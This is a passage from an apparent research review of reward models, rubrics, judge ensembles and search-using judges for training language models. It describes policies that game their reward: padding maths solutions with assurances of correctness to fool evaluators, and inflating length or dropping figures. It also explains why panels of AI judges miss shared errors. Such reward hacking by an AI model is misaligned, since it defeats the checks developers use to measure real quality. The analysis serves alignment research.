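The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gunjal's best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers, which already contained what mattered, while the judges in RubricBench had only the prompt. RubricBench also selected pairs that mislead judges, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. A rubric that misses some criteria can still guide training usefully, because it affects thousands of answers and the omissions may partly cancel out. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models failed to reproduce the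 fine-grained clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions, or training it on human-written ones, brought its rubrics closer to the physicians'.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a study in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. Even when the criteria are good, the combined scores may not match an expert's overall judgement. The survey also cites a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with true quality, against 0.91 for direct comparison of the documents.

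RubricBench provides little evidence about contested criteria because its senior reviewer kept only the criteria that both annotators supported and removed subjective ones. The human rubrics therefore list only what people agree an answer must do. For a wedding toast, that might be little more than mentioning the couple.

### Rubrics and reward models for creative writing

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. Training directly on Opus's scores raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100, but required a huge number of judgements. They then had a copy of Qwen3-8B score the stories instead, and measured how much of the 39-point gain they could recover with far fewer judgements from Opus.

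| How the small model scored stories | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| With the expert's grading instructions | 8% |
| With rubrics that Opus wrote from graded examples | Up to 35% |
| After training on the expert's full critiques | About 80%, or 100% with more critiques |

The rubrics helped at first, but after one round of training, rewriting them brought little improvement. Rubrics written for each story prompt barely helped, while showing the judge a few graded stories for each prompt recovered about 35%. Examples and critiques may convey a taste that a list of criteria leaves out. When the researchers trained the small judge on the expert's scores without the critiques, overoptimisation began sooner.

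In a second task, planning alignment experiments, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, while the plain grading instructions recovered 39%. So rubrics don't reliably improve on plain instructions, even when a capable author writes them. The expert in both tasks was a language model with one set of preferences, and a human writer's taste could be harder for a small model to learn.

*R2-Write* (2026) reports more encouraging agreement with people. Three experts reviewed the rubric-based marks that LLM judges had given to 50 pieces of creative writing, and accepted 89.3% of the marks. But the experts saw each mark and the reasons for it before deciding, which makes it easy to accept a plausible 7 for a piece they would have given a 5. It would be a harder test to have the experts mark the pieces themselves before seeing the judges' marks.

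Another approach skips the explicit rubric and trains a generative reward model on writers' choices. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled with professional screenwriters' preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained the reward model to imitate this reasoning on the roughly 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. They used the remaining pairs, along with new pairs on which several language models all agreed, for reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for matching the label and −1 for not matching it.

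The trained generative model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs of stories. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with them on 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0%, and a scalar Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model as the generative one on 54.1%. In 62.7% of comparisons, people preferred stories from a policy trained with the generative model to stories from a similar policy trained with the scalar model.

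This is good evidence that a reward model can learn a particular group's taste in stories. How close 68.3% is to the best possible result depends on how often two screenwriters agree. The source of the training labels is unclear, because they are attributed to screenwriters in the main text but to language models in an appendix. Either way, each pair has only one label, and requiring the models to be unanimous removes the stories they disagree about but keeps any mistakes they share. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects its annotators and may miss other aesthetic and cultural perspectives.

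### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

All these methods reward a critique for reaching the right verdict. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a bad critique will often reach the right one by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. When the verdict matched the label, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number.

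Guessing could explain much of this. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will lack sound reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures are close to that, with 82% accuracy and 26% flawed critiques.

In one illustration, a judge correctly picks the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but describes both as factually correct and praises the winner's structure. A human critic faults the other answer for historical inaccuracies. Training would still give the judge full reward for its correct choice, and might teach it to look for structure in later comparisons.

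Wang and colleagues tried to reward the reasons as well. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the reward model's critique, and measures how far they overlap. With P = 1 for sufficient overlap and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\lambda P & \text{if the verdict is right}\\0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\end{cases}$$

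where λ sets how much the reasons count. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap measure identified the sound ones with 92% accuracy. Asking the same model directly whether a critique was sound gave 73%. Training used a cheaper model, which reached 86%.

Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward on pairs without critiques, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. When they instead rewarded reasons where human critiques existed and only verdicts elsewhere, the results were worse than when they ignored the critiques.

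The paper reports that rewarding reasons raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But its results for the individual benchmarks average 63.4%, so the gain appears to be about 1.9 points rather than 3.2. On the two story and writing benchmarks, the gains were 0.4 points (LitBench) and 2.0 points (WritingPreferenceBench). The effect on a policy was larger. After reinforcement learning with each reward model, four LLM judges preferred the policy trained with the new reward model in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%, although the new policy's answers were shorter.

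Human critiques can identify a factual error for a reward model, which a bare label can't. But the annotator has to know the fact, and the reward model still needs other facts to judge later responses. On contested criteria, a critique records one person's reasons. In another of the paper's examples, the task is a message to a friend who has lost his job. The judge preferred the upbeat version because it would lift his spirits, but the human critique called it toxic positivity. Some friends would want cheering up and others would want sympathy, yet the overlap measure treats the annotator's view as correct.

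## Ensembles and panels of judges

Adding up 32 critiques from DeepSeek-GRM barely improved its judgement of correctness, because the same model wrote them all and repeated most of its mistakes. A developer can instead combine scores from a group of different models, called an ensemble, or a panel if the models are LLM judges. If an answer exploits a flaw in one model, the others should give it an ordinary score unless they share the flaw.

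### Ways to combine scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare it with two more cautious rules. If k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, the three rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

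where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose one answer invents opening hours for the pharmacy and gets scores of 2, 2 and 8, while "please ring them" gets 3 from all three models:

| Rule | Invented hours | "Please ring them" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| Worst case | 2 | 3 |
| Mean minus penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0 | 3 |

The mean relies on errors in different directions cancelling out, but here one large error decides the result. The worst-case rule needs only one model that doesn't overrate the answer, but it can also reject a good answer because one model underrates it. The penalty works if the models disagree about overrated answers, but if all three give the invented hours a score of 8, every rule gives them 8 too.

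*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with the worst-case rule. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores, so one model may score a pair of answers 103 and 101 while another scores the same pair 3 and 1. The minimum then always comes from the second model, and the first has no effect on the result. The mean still ranks the two answers correctly, because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change their order. Eisenstein and colleagues make the models' scores comparable by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

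*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models on the same preference data, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averages their weights into one model. Scoring an answer then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, whereas an ordinary ensemble of ten takes ten times as much. The averaging works because all the members start from the same pretrained language model and stay close to it. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce a useless model. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but didn't prevent it.

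Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging models' weights, unlike averaging their scores, reduces memorisation of corrupted labels, because each training run memorises them differently. They count disagreement among annotators as one source of inconsistent labels, so averaging weights might remove a rare but sincere preference along with the misclicks.

### Shared and independent errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors averaging removes. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's error on an answer is c + u_j. The shared part, c, is the same for every judge, perhaps because they all overrate a confident tone. The independent part, u_j, belongs to one judge and might come from the random order of its training data. The average error of J judges then has the variance

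$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the error shared by all judges and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 1, a single judge's total error has a variance of 2. Averaging the scores of five judges reduces it to 1.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01, but no number of judges can bring it below 1.

An error does no harm to the choice between answers if it is the same for all of them. A panel that scores every answer to the pharmacy question two points too high still picks the same one. Errors that vary between answers do affect the choice, and the potential damage grows with the number of answers. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, then picking the top-scoring of K answers loses on average at most

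$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in quality compared with picking the best one. Averaging over more judges lowers v only as far as the shared part.

### The first experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

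In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The worst-case rule and the penalty for disagreement showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drift. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy improve much less. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

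Random flips are an easy kind of disagreement for an ensemble, though, because they contain no pattern that all five members could learn and apply to new answers. If a quarter of annotators consistently wanted shorter answers, every member would train on that pattern.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and made the members of their ensembles more varied. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

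This variety made the ensembles more useful. The researchers used best-of-n to pick summaries of Reddit posts and compared them with summaries from the original policy:

| What picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, fine-tuned with different seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The researchers used a larger reward model to pick the winners. It was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles over single models, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

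Pretraining five language models is expensive. Averaging the members' weights lets a developer run one model instead of five, but it only works if the members share the same pretraining. The cheapest ensembles to run therefore lack the more useful variety that comes from separate pretraining.

The choice of models in an ensemble seems to matter more than how their scores are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and that taking the worst case was generally inferior, which differs from the results with flipped labels. More recently, Fu and Xue (2026) trained four small reward models with different seeds in *UMM-RM*. On pairs judged for helpfulness, the mean, the worst case and the penalty for disagreement were right 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% of the time. Fu and Xue's own method, which trains several copies of parts of one network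 and merges them, produced better policies than these ensembles. The gold scores of those policies still fell after peaking, and the gold model had been trained on the same preference data, so it couldn't reveal errors that came from the data.

### Errors that every member shares

Even with different pretraining, the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues failed in ways that are easy to see in the trained policies:

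| Task | What happened after training |
|---|---|
| Answering as a helpful assistant | About half the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the post |
| Summarising news without contradicting the article | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

The summaries that annotators preferred were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but each reward model learned that difference, and training the policy amplified it. The votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that length is also a common reason for annotators to disagree, so the ensemble helped turn a slight average preference on a contested criterion into a consistent tendency to write longer summaries. The news task shows a different problem, in that all the ensemble members rewarded summaries that avoided errors in figures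 by leaving figures out.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why penalizing disagreement within an ensemble doesn't catch errors that all its members share. The members tend to disagree about answers that are close in quality and similar to those in their training data. When the policy moves far from those answers, the members may all extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong score.

Suppose each reward model in an ensemble comes from an independent run of the same training process, and let r̄ be the average score over all the runs that process could produce. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of members n increases, the true quality of the policy trained on their mean score approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The policy trained on r̄ is the best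 one for the chosen penalty on drift if r̄ is the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges just as reliably on the policy for the biased reward.

The Apple paper presents this as a proof that ensembles mitigate reward hacking, but the proof holds only if the errors average out to zero. The paper includes no ensemble experiments. The rate may also be less helpful than it looks, because the gap is multiplied by a constant that can grow exponentially as the penalty on drift weakens.

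For example, every training run on the Pell Grant votes estimates a reward gap of about 1.39, plus or minus some noise, in favour of O, the answer that doesn't mention the grant. Averaging a thousand runs removes the noise, but the gap is still about 1.39.

Members from different developers can also share an error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without showing the evaluator the correct answers. The reward was based on the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to fill its solutions with assurances that the answer must be right.

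They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted. Since the method averages the logarithms of the probabilities, one evaluator that gave "No" a probability near 1 would have lowered the reward a lot. These evaluators were all fairly small, and stronger ones might well have delayed the collapse. But a single evaluator that was given the true answer in only 1% of its prompts largely prevented it.

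### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error in a panel of larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calculation uses a formula from survey sampling. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In the model with a shared and an independent part, ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, more judges would add very little:

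| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The judges read two short texts and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 human annotators. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, more than half of the 51.

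The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Using only one judge from each developer hardly helped either, because errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers (0.389) as between models from the same developer (about 0.44). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

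This task differs from scoring chatbot answers. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, and counted a judge as wrong even when it chose a reasonable minority reading. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, so ambiguity isn't the main explanation.

Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The correlation was 0.440, which makes the panel worth 1.99 votes, and the best judge (95.5%) again beat the majority vote (92.7%). The result carries over fairly well to LLM judges that compare answers. There is less evidence for other scoring models. Afrin and Shihab estimate that their panels of four were worth about 1.5 votes, but they measured errors against another learned model. They prove that any noise in the reference model looks like an error shared by the whole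 panel, so the true figure may be higher.

Optimisation can quickly cancel the benefit of using a panel. If scoring errors are normally distributed and have the correlation Kohli found, the expected largest error among 130 answers scored by all nine judges is about the same as among 16 answers scored by one judge.

### When a panel helps

Two or three effective votes can still be worth having. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel at Amazon to check labels for product descriptions. Seven language models, each with three prompts, judged whether a description supports a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 effective votes. Even so, the majority vote matched the final label for 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

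These figures make the panel look slightly better than it is. Experts decided the final label only for the 11% of products where the majority disagreed with the original label. For the rest, the researchers accepted the panel's verdict, which counted any dissenting judge as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of those verdicts overturned 3%, so the effect is probably small.

Unlike many reward models, the panel's judges had everything they needed in the description and could answer that the text left the matter open. Most remaining mistakes would be slips or differences in reading, which a majority can often correct. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

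Afrin and Shihab found a smaller benefit when they used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. A weak model had written the answers, and only 44 problems had a correct one. The mean of the five judges picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the best single judge did so for 9. The worst-case rule and the penalty for disagreement each picked correct answers for 13, which is no real improvement on the mean with so few problems. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one.

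An ensemble seems most useful against mistakes that vary between training runs or that a judge makes despite having the evidence. It seems less useful when there is no agreed standard or the members lack a needed fact. If three of four annotators preferred a wedding toast that teases the groom, every member trained on the majority label learns to prefer it, whatever its random seed. No member's training text includes a pharmacy's Sunday hours if no website lists them. Members trained before a fact changed may all share the outdated version.

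When ensemble members lack a fact, their guesses may still differ, and averaging their scores then helps somewhat. Both answers get about the same mean score, so the policy gains less by inventing hours. Averaging doesn't provide this protection if the members all rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone.

### What disagreement between members reveals

A developer might hope to use disagreement within a panel to find the prompts that need a person's attention. In the model with shared and independent errors, the expected spread of the judges' scores for an answer is

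$$\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The shared error c doesn't appear in this formula. Spread therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can recover the shared part of the judges' error. Suppose nine judges all give an answer 9 out of 10. Its true quality may be 9, or it may be 4, with every judge overrating it by 5. Both cases produce the same scores, so telling them apart takes information from outside the panel, such as an answer key or a person who knows the facts.

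Another model isn't a reliable standard for measuring a panel's error. Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two models they had kept out of their panels and found a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, the size of a panel's measured error therefore depended on which model they compared it with. Contested criteria pose a more basic problem, because there is no single true quality to compare the scores with.

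Disagreement among judges helps identify uncertain verdicts. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. In the Amazon study, the expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, while accuracy was only 65.1% for the few products where fewer than half the judges chose the same label. Having a person review those products would be a good use of time. But a person who reviewed only the items that judges disagreed on would never see the nine judges' 29 unanimous errors.

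Disagreement among models is a much weaker guide to cases where people disagree. Across Kohli's items, the panel's disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among the 100 annotators. An ensemble of reward models trained on majority labels may do worse still. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way was most decisive on the pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, and five models trained on the same labels would probably all strongly favor the same answer. Reward models that predict a spread of scores address this problem more directly.

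Members trained on different groups' labels would have a better reason to disagree, since the groups' preferences may differ, but the combining rule would then be choosing how to weigh those preferences. Suppose one group's model scores the teasing toast 9 and another's scores it 3, while both score the sweet toast 6. The means are equal, so any penalty for disagreement selects the sweet toast. That may be wise at a wedding, but it is a decision to avoid offence, not a correction of a scoring error.

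Averaging can also override a member with better information. Suppose three reward models score the invented pharmacy hours 8 and "please ring them" 3. A fourth has access to the real hours and scores them 0 and 3. The mean favours the invented hours, by 6 to 3. The worst-case rule selects the honest answer, because here one member can detect that the hours are wrong.

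## Search tools and reference answers

A reward model given the pharmacy's real opening hours could identify the right answer, even if its training text left them out. Developers can supply such facts by letting the model search for evidence while it scores an answer, or by giving it a reference answer prepared in advance.

Reward models that use tools date back to at least 2023, when Lei Li and colleagues introduced Themis, which could use a calendar, a code interpreter or web search. It needed a customised architecture and its own training, so developers couldn't combine it with the strongest commercial models. Findeis, Weers and colleagues later tested Themis on several of their own datasets in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), and it scored 48.0% to 49.5%, no better than guessing. They note that their set-up may have been at fault,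 because Themis's code tool expects unit tests that their data didn't include.

### How RewardAgent checks a claim

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe RewardAgent, which adds separate checks to an ordinary reward model. A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks it calls for. If the answers are likely to contain factual claims, the router calls a fact checker, which takes two answers at a time and works in four steps:

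1. It names the main point on which the answers contradict each other.
2. It writes a query that could settle the point.
3. It gathers evidence, either from a search engine or by asking a language model what it remembers.
4. It scores the factual accuracy of each answer in the light of that evidence.

For the pharmacy, the contradiction would be "open until four" against "closed", and the query would be the pharmacy's name with "Sunday opening hours". A second checker handles requirements such as a word limit by writing a short Python program for each one and running it on the answer. The last module, the judger, adds everything up:

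$$r(x,y)=\lambda\,r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_{i\in A_x}w_i\,a_i(x,y)$$

Here r_RM is the ordinary preference score, A_x is the set of checks the router chose for prompt x, and a_i is the result of check i. Peng and colleagues set λ and every weight w_i to 1.

When a reward adds preference and fact-checking scores with fixed weights, a strong preference for style can outweigh a factual error. Suppose the preference model gives the invented hours 0.8 and the true hours 0.5, while the fact checker gives them 0 and 1. With equal weights, the true hours score higher, 1.5 to 0.8. If the preference model instead gave the invented hours 5 and the true hours 2, the invented hours would score higher, 5 to 3.

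Earlier fact checkers split an answer into single claims and searched for each one. Checking only a contradiction between two answers takes far fewer searches, but the checker never examines a false claim that both answers share, and answers from the same policy often share mistakes. It can also miss errors in long answers, because it is told to find only one contradiction per pair.

### Why search lowered the score

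The preference model in these experiments was ArmoRM. GPT-4o mini or Llama 3 8B handled the other steps, except that a separate coding model wrote the programs for the Llama version. The overall score is the average of the other four columns. In RM-Bench's hard setting, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. IFBench tests whether answers follow instructions.

| Version | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge | IFBench | Overall |
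|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, memory | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 76.6 | 70.3 |
| RewardAgent, Llama, memory | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent, Llama, search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 62.5 |

The best version improved on ArmoRM by 16 points without looking anything up. When Peng and colleagues replaced its fact-checking steps with a single request to GPT-4o mini for a score, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. Neither version had outside information, so the steps accounted for the difference in accuracy. GPT-4o mini had apparently learned many of the answers but didn't use them until it was prompted to name the contradiction and recall evidence about it. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they had judges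 solve a problem before grading it.

Replacing memory with Google results lowered the JudgeBench score by 7.5 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results may have contained noise or irrelevant text, but they didn't test this. Noise probably explains some of the drop, since every search returns some irrelevant text, but I doubt it explains all of it.

The kind of question probably matters more. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in university subjects. The answers haven't changed since the model's training, and the textbooks behind them are well represented in training text. A web search for a question that combines two formulas will mostly find pages about each formula, and few that state the result. For an exam like this, GPT-4o mini's memory may be the better source. The experiment also swapped one source for the other,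 so it doesn't show what happens when a judge uses both.

Search raised the Llama version's JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 55.2%, a gain of three or four pairs out of 154. This seems to be only weak evidence against the noise explanation, because the gain is small and the Llama router often failed to call the right check. When the researchers chose the check themselves, the score without search rose to 73.1%.

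Even the GPT-4o mini result is a difference of only 11 or 12 pairs. If the two versions disagreed on 40 pairs, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. IFBench also shows how much results on small samples can vary. With search, accuracy fell by 11 points on its easiest subset and rose by 11 on the next, although a web search can't determine whether an answer has the right number of paragraphs.

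A better test of the noise explanation would be to give the judge a page known to contain the answer, first alone and then among the other search results. If the judge did well only when it saw the page alone, noise would be the problem.

### Training a judge to search

RewardAgent follows a fixed procedure. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenReward, to decide when to search and what to search for. While comparing two long answers, the model can pause its reasoning to query Wikipedia, arXiv (an archive of scientific papers) or the medical database PubMed. It reads the results, searches again if necessary, and picks the better answer.

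The training reward has a part for the verdict and a part for choosing a suitable tool:

$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}+\operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{verdict}})\cdot\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

With λ = 0.5, a correct verdict earns 1, or 1.5 if the model also used the right tool. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however well the model searched. Without the tool reward, the model stopped searching and guessed. When it received the tool reward regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much. The second failure resembles what happened with the bonus for boxed answers in Rufus-Air.

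Labelling long answers by hand is expensive, so the researchers generated about 27,000 training pairs automatically. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with the document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as the better one. On test pairs made the same way, the results were:

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
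|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no tools | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o, with tools | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

The 91.3% probably overstates how well OpenReward judges facts. The labels record which answer was written with the document, and the other answer may also be correct. The other answer's wording sometimes reveals that it was written without the document. One printed example opens with a statement that the provided information doesn't cover the topic and that the model will rely on its own knowledge. A judge can learn to spot such phrases without searching. RM-R1's 68.0% suggests that these cues don't fully explain OpenReward's score, though the two models also differed in their earlier training. Oddly, strong judges scored below chance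 on medicine, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36%. They usually preferred the answers written without the document, and the paper doesn't show that doctors would disagree.

OpenReward averaged 78.5% on two benchmarks made by other teams, while RRM-7B, a reasoning judge without search, averaged 78.1%. OpenReward learned efficiently, since RRM-7B had trained on about fifteen times as many examples. However, these results on ordinary preference pairs provide little evidence that search helps.

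A reward model may also run a search without basing its verdict on the results. In an example the paper presents as a success, OpenReward compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searches Wikipedia, finds text about Slavic influences that fits answer A, and picks A because it's more detailed and specific. The preference for detail that affects ordinary reward models could have led to the same verdict without a search.

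The Wikipedia tool also uses a copy from 2018. OpenReward could query it all day without learning who won an election in 2020.

### Code, long factual answers and mathematics

Findeis and colleagues added tools to existing LLM judges. A language model first decides whether a web fact check, a code run or a calculation would help to judge an answer. If it expects no tool to help, the original judge decides alone. They tried this with several judges, whose prompts ranged from a single line to the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first.

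| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

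Running code helped most. Without it, every judge did worse than chance, because GPT-4 wrote the wrong programs and the judges tended to prefer them to the correct ones. They may have favoured a style close to their own. Running a program gives the judge evidence other than style, such as a crash or a wrong number.

The factual task used 100 pairs of similar answers, with one to three errors, such as a wrong date, planted in one answer of each pair. The fact checker splits an answer into claims and searches for each. It added 18 points to the simple judge, but switching that judge to the ArenaHard prompt added 15 without any search. Adding search to the ArenaHard prompt gained only two more points, or about two pairs. Human annotators who didn't call a tie identified the altered answer 77% of the time. The best judges did slightly better, though the annotators were presumably not checking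 every date.

Tools gave mixed results in mathematics. They helped on RewardMATH, but less so on a hard set built from the 116 problems that GPT-4o got wrong in GSM8k, a collection of school problems. Judges with tools scored only about 56% on that set, and the ArenaHard judge did better without them. A calculator may be little use to a model that has misread the problem, because the model will enter the wrong calculation.

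Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter, without the surrounding steps, didn't noticeably improve its performance on any of the four tasks Findeis and colleagues tried. Tools could also lead the judge to overlook the criterion that mattered. In 9 of the 30 failures the researchers inspected, the judge had used an unsuitable tool. For example, when a dangerous request called for a refusal, the judge sometimes fact-checked both replies and chose the more accurate one.

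### Finding the evidence and failing to use it

Two studies from October 2026 looked at where newer models go wrong when they search. Both tested models that answer questions or check claims rather than reward models, but a judge with a search engine has to do the same work.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as a footballer's club or a drug's label. In one test in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

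Search still raised accuracy at checking claims on these questions by 27 to 42 points across seven model set-ups that shared the same saved search results. This differs greatly from RewardAgent's outcome and supports the idea that exam questions were a poor test of search. However, these models are much newer than GPT-4o mini, and the researchers made sure the right page was always among the results.

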